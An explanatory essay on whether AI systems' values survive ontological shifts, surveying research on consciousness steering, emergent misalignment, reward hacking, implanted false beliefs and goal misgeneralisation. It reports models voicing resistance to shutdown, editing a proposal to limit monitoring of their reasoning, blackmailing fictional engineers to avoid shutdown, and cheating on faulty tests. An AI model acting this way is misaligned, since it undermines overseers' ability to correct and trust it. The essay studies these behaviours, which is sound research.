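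In some versions of shard theory, values seem almost impossible to lose. In one, the mind contains a planner that tries to satisfy the shards as well as it can in any world. It regularly applies old preferences to situations they don't fit, so an ontological shift is only a larger case of its normal work. A person who loses her faith and one who finds it are both still trying to satisfy their shards. On this account, the planner will always have some interpretation to act on, as long as the mind has shards and a model of the world. But a shard often has several acceptable interpretations, and the planner can choose one that the designers would have ruled out. Turner's agent could revise its physics many times without ever being unsure what to do, and still end up making cut glass instead of diamonds.

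## What trained AI systems show so far

Researchers could test AI systems much as they could test people, by offering them the same choices before and after an ontological shift. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Researchers have come fairly close in a few studies, where they changed what a language model believed about minds or about itself and then asked it what it wanted.

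Most studies of AI systems' values involve changes other than ontological shifts. If developers train a chatbot on rude replies and it becomes rude, they have retrained its values directly. If a polite chatbot becomes rude whenever someone writes to it in Finnish, the cause is a change of *data distribution*, the range of inputs the system receives. Both can happen without the chatbot changing its view of what the world contains, so such results can show how easily a system's values change, but not whether they would survive an ontological shift.

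### Which things have minds

On Dai's account, people's values depend on dividing the world into oneself, other people and "dumb matter". Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, moved the boundary between minds and matter in three small chat models. One of their methods removed the direction in a model's internal activity that makes it refuse harmful requests, which roughly undoes its safety training. The other added a "consciousness vector", a direction along which a model agrees more strongly that it is conscious. They then asked the models how far various things have minds, on a scale from 0 to 10:

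| | Ordinary model | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness vector added | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | not asked |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Natural things other than animals | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | not reported |

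Kim and colleagues also asked the models 95 questions from a long-running American survey, covering religion, moral values, feelings, hope and freedom. Both methods brought the models' answers closer to the public's. The consciousness vector had about 2.6 times as much effect as removing the refusal direction, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which de Blanc also used. Its effect was largest on the questions about values. The models' scores on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs didn't change significantly.

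The models' views of what has a mind and their stated values changed together. This is probably the closest existing result to measuring values after an ontological shift, but it is hard to interpret. With the consciousness vector, the models rated technology nearly the same as they rated humans, so their survey answers became more like people's while their view of machines became much less like people's. The vector may have changed what the models took to have a mind, or it may partly have made them more inclined to give high ratings and to agree.

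Kim and colleagues also gave the models no reason to change their views. They altered the models' internal activity while the models were running, which is more like giving someone a drug than showing them evidence. Closeness to public opinion is also a poor measure of whether a value has survived. A model whose values include sparing conscious beings pain should extend that concern to machines if it comes to think machines are conscious, and this would make its views less like the average American's.

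### Telling a model that it is conscious

Other researchers have changed a model's picture of itself by training. *Consciousness Cluster* describes an experiment on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that normally denies being conscious. The researchers *fine-tuned* the model, which means they trained it further on a small dataset, here 600 examples that taught it to say it was conscious and had feelings while still calling itself an AI. None of the examples mentioned the 20 preferences that the researchers then measured. Chua, one of the researchers, advised anyone repeating the experiment to avoid training answers such as one about feeling angry at being shut down, because these would teach the model what to prefer.

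After the training, GPT-4.1's answers sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down. They also expressed a wish for lasting memory, objected to people monitoring the model's reasoning, and said that language models deserve moral consideration. When a simulated user invited the model to edit a proposal for monitoring AI reasoning, it sometimes added clauses to limit the monitoring. Its answers about wanting a body did not clearly change. Two other models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, changed in the same ways, but less.

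GPT-4.1 may have kept its values when it changed its mind about what it was, although it first appeared to change them. A commenter on the post pointed out that people commonly connect being conscious with having moral worth, and thought most of the model's new preferences followed from this. If so, the model may have valued the protection of conscious beings all along and only started to count itself as one. Similarly, a child who doesn't want to hurt living things might start being careful with trees after learning that they are alive, because she still holds the same value.

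GPT-4.1 may also have only learned to play a part. Instructing the ordinary model to act as if it were conscious produced much stronger effects than the training did. Asking the trained model about shutting down another AI that it believes isn't conscious could separate these explanations. If it cares about consciousness, it should object much less than it does to its own shutdown, whereas a model playing a rebellious machine might object just as much.

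One older value, helpfulness, did hold up fairly well. The models kept helping even with tasks that they said conflicted with their new preferences, and the researchers didn't catch them undermining those tasks. In one of ten prompt settings, a model sometimes said it wanted unlimited autonomy, but its stated reason was to keep helping users.

How much self-description affects conduct seems to depend on the model. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) fine-tuned models on text about autonomy, inner perception and self-preservation, then separately measured several parts of cooperative behaviour, including whether a model commits to an answer and whether it stays accurate when a user disagrees. These measures didn't change together across base models. That fits conditional convergence better than general convergence, although the training changed how the models talked about themselves and may also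 have changed what they believed.

A model's beliefs about itself can also affect what it does when nobody mentions consciousness. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions reflected one belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable" or "I am worthless", or its opposite. The models then answered a questionnaire with six possible replies to each question, one for each belief. On kinds of question that the training hadn't covered, they chose the reply matching the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training.

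The effects extended to unrelated tasks. Models trained on reactions from someone who feels incapable answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief, even though they had answered the same factual questions correctly before. Training on reactions from someone who feels worthless made models less likely to mention needs of their own.

The models already had the concept of an incapable person, and the training changed whom they applied it to, so this isn't really an ontological shift. It also doesn't show that their values changed. A model that cares about accuracy and has come to doubt its own ability has a good reason to say "I don't know" more often, just as the mother who stops believing in prayer has a good reason to stop praying.

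### Planting a false fact

Researchers often use *synthetic document finetuning* to change a model's beliefs about the outside world. They have one model write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that take a claim for granted, then train another model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply models hold beliefs implanted this way. They mainly used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and gave it 24 false facts, one at a time. These ranged from the unremarkable, such as a golfer turning down a contract, to the absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

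Training implanted plausible false claims surprisingly deeply. A model that had learned that people bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F used the higher temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven. It usually maintained the claim when another model argued against it over four turns, and longer reasoning hardly weakened beliefs of this kind. Linear probes for truth classified most implanted claims as true. When Slocum and colleagues trained probes on a smaller model specifically to find the false implants, the probes missed only the most plausible ones.

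Simply telling a model a false fact worked less well, since the model would use the fact but often abandoned it in an argument. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a compromise, training models to adopt any facts in their instructions. This produced stronger beliefs than ordinary instructions did, but the models still abandoned them when someone kept disagreeing.

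The models' belief in the absurd facts was brittle even after training on documents. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when researchers asked it to criticise a passage stating the law. This looks a little like Dai's account of physics students, who keep their old mental model and use the new one when a problem requires it.

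The technique works worst for the beliefs that would be most useful for studying ontological shifts. Telling a model that there are no solid objects would contradict far more of its training than telling it something false about a golfer. Even the false law of gravity changes only an exponent and still describes the same planets. Slocum and colleagues didn't test whether the models' values changed, and they say that values and larger systems of connected beliefs still need study.

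### From insecure code to bad character

Very narrow training can greatly change a language model's values. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without mentioning the security flaws. The model then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment* and have since produced it in other models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it occurs across model sizes and families, even when the training can adjust only a tiny part of the network.

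Emergent misalignment results from direct retraining rather than an ontological shift. Nobody taught the models that people have no feelings, or anything else that would give them a new reason to be harmful. But how their concepts are organised still matters. Wang and colleagues (2025) found features inside models that correspond to misaligned "personas" and control the effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) cites work that found similar directions in separately fine-tuned models. A natural explanation is that the model already has a concept of a malicious character, and the training makes it act like that character rather than teaching it a single bad habit.

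Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, add some support for this. They could predict how badly a model would answer a question after narrow training from its internal activity while reading that question before the training. They also varied the training schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. If the broad change is easier for a network to learn, that is the sort of preference for simplicity Ngo describes.

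The explanation remains disputed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that nobody can yet test the proposed explanations against one another. It also cites evidence that measured misalignment changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual measure can fail to distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

The effects of fine-tuning can spread along the lines of a particular concept without causing emergent misalignment. When Wu and colleagues tested their models with the questions used to detect emergent misalignment, at most 0.1 percent of the answers were misaligned, compared with 8.9 to 17.4 percent for models trained to show the effect.

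### A belief that later training ignored

Jose and Stastny combined the two lines of research. They studied *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high reward by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this can develop emergent misalignment. Earlier researchers had found that they could prevent this misalignment by telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat on the tests, but it doesn't become worse in other ways, presumably because cheating with permission isn't a sign of bad character.

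Jose and Stastny tested whether they could teach a model this idea in advance. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then praised reward hacking, defended this view in debates and approved of its own cheating. It believed what the documents claimed, according to tests that Slocum and colleagues had developed.

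Then they trained it on programming problems with faulty tests, where it learned to cheat. The instruction that hacking was acceptable prevented emergent misalignment in the ordinary model, but the implanted belief did not. Each of the four runs with the implanted belief ended with a misalignment score between 0.37 and 0.55. The five runs of the ordinary model, without the instruction, ended between 0.25 and 0.36. The documents had therefore made things worse. (They also caused some misalignment before the model learned to cheat, on one of the evaluations, but the difference remained when Jose and Stastny left that evaluation out.)

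A second set of documents, which said that reward hackers tend to judge actions by their consequences, worked as intended. The model didn't already make this connection, but when a model trained on the documents learned to cheat, it gave many more answers of that kind to ethical questions. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association much more easily than they can break an old one. They used only one model and one training environment, and far less text than the model had originally learned from, so a larger effort might break an old association.

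The implanted belief is about what counts as good conduct, so the experiment is closer to retraining values than to changing an ontology. It still suggests that a system's statements may be a poor test of an ontological shift. The model described reward hacking in new terms and gave arguments for them, but its further learning followed the old connection between cheating and bad character. A system might similarly produce statements that persons don't exist while still acting on its old concept of a person. A researcher who relied on those statements would conclude that the system's values had survived a conceptual change, when the concepts behind those values hadn't changed.

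### Goals in unfamiliar situations

Before language models became the usual subject, researchers studied similar problems in agents that play simple games. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts how Langosco and colleagues (2022) demonstrated *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent remains competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. In their best-known example, an agent learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end.

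The agent's training fitted "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" equally well, so its goal was underdetermined, as in the corridor example. Here, though, moving the coin changed the data distribution without requiring the agent to change its picture of the world. An ontological shift could cause the same failure, because it also produces cases where two goals that used to agree require different actions.

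Researchers have since looked for ways to reduce the problem. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that propose targets for themselves and use a separate component to estimate whether each one is feasible. If the estimates are accurate, the agent can reject some bad targets because it can't reach them. This check would not rule out the right-hand end of a level, which the agent can reach.

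Correct labels don't remove the ambiguity either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that learns to judge whether code is correct. Even if every training label is right, the system may instead learn to predict what a human engineer would say about the code. The difference appears only when the code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

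Developers can give language models reasons along with examples. In earlier tests, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of its Claude models. Training on responses that only showed good behaviour lowered the blackmail rate from 22 percent to 15 percent. Training on the same responses, rewritten to include deliberation about the model's values, lowered it to 3 percent.

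Training on prompts very close to the test could also suppress the blackmail, but it didn't improve the models' behaviour on a separate set of tests. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on documents about the principles the company wants Claude to follow, and on stories about admirable AIs, did improve behaviour on those tests, even though the documents and stories looked nothing like them. A reason can rule out translations that an example leaves open. Someone who has only seen a friend refuse to blackmail an engineer doesn't know whether the friend would blackmail a journalist, but may be able to tell from the friend's explanation.

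Results from other companies' models are mixed. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports training Google's Gemini 3 Flash on documents about its character and then on conversations that displayed that character. The conversations instilled the traits robustly, including in situations unlike those in training. But Jose and Stastny cite work by Korbak and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI, who found that the effects of training on documents about alignment often disappeared after further training and didn't carry over to more realistic tests.

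These researchers all trained values directly and then changed the situation. The engineer in a blackmail scenario is a person, like those in the training documents, so a model can apply its principles there without revising its ontology. A principle about respecting persons would be harder to apply to a group mind, and the reasons developers gave might not cover what makes something a person.

### Arguments and surroundings

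An argument can also change an ontology, as Parfit's argument about personal identity did for Ngo's egoist, but so far researchers have mostly had language models argue about particular cases. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models debated who was to blame in moral dilemmas. When they reached agreement, the values they cited also became more alike. The debate may have changed a model's values, or the model may have cited new values to fit its new verdict.

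Practice in arguing doesn't necessarily make a model's values firmer. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model wrote arguments about dilemmas, judged them in pairs and learned from the winners. Its judgments of argument quality resembled those of human raters, and the training made it more decisive. But it was also easily swayed, and the researchers warn that training can make a model more consistent without improving its moral judgment.

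A model's stated values can also vary with context that nobody intends as an argument. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that the moral wording of a dilemma affected models' verdicts differently in different languages. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) examines whether ordinary activities, such as doing research, can accidentally shift a model's beliefs. These are changes in what the model reads, and translating a dilemma from English into Spanish does not change the kinds of things it describes.

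People may be unsteady in similar ways. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) cites experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so, although critics dispute such findings. This unsteadiness makes ontological shifts harder to study in both people and models. If a model's answers differ from one prompt to another, a researcher can't attribute the difference to a new ontology without first measuring how much the answers vary without one.

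It is also uncertain how much a model's stated preferences affect its behaviour. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, argue that a model can't strategically pursue a misaligned goal unless its preferences influence what it does. *Consciousness Cluster* warns that what models say they prefer doesn't always predict how they behave. A model could therefore give a new answer to a survey question and still act as before.

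### Learning from human writing

Even a perfect experiment on a language model would not show why its values had survived, because the model might only be repeating human ways of reinterpreting values that it learned from its training text. People have written, for example, about losing their faith and still caring for the poor, or about accepting that the mind is physical and still opposing cruelty.

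The study by Wu and colleagues shows how hard these possibilities are to separate. They used the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory of core beliefs, which therapists use to treat depression, to predict where the effects of their training would spread. The prediction held in ten models. This may be because any learner organises its beliefs about itself the way Beck describes, but it may also be because the models were trained on many descriptions of how people who feel worthless think and act.

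The new preferences in *Consciousness Cluster* have the same problem. The commenter who connected them with moral worth thought that language models had learned the wish for moral standing from people, along with much else. The researchers also trained a version of GPT-4.1 to claim that it was a conscious human. It behaved somewhat differently from the version that claimed to be a conscious AI, so the latter wasn't only imitating people. But human writing also includes many stories about conscious machines that don't want to be switched off.

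Most current language models also share one basic architecture, the *transformer*. Wu and colleagues tested models from three families, the largest about 40 times the size of the smallest. The models' agreement shows that the result isn't due to certain quirks of a single model, but it is much weaker evidence about learners with a different design. As with the close agreement between language models' representations, the shared architecture and overlapping training text may explain much of it. Ten such models provide more evidence than one, but far less than ten independent learning systems would.

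Agents that learn games from scratch avoid the first of these problems, because they can be trained without any text. Langosco and colleagues' agent, for example, could not have learned to run past the coin from human writing. But such agents usually have a simple model of the world and no occasion to replace it.

Researchers could train an agent in a simulated world of solid objects, reward it for protecting some of them, and then let it discover that the objects are made of smaller parts that can separate and recombine. They could then give it tasks that require planning in terms of the parts, and check whether it still protects the same objects. In half of the runs, they could stop the reward before the discovery. If only the agents that were still rewarded kept protecting the objects, that would be evidence that a learner needs continuing correction to keep its values, as Pope's account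 of human reward suggests. Repeating the experiment with several architectures would show how much the result depends on the agent's design.
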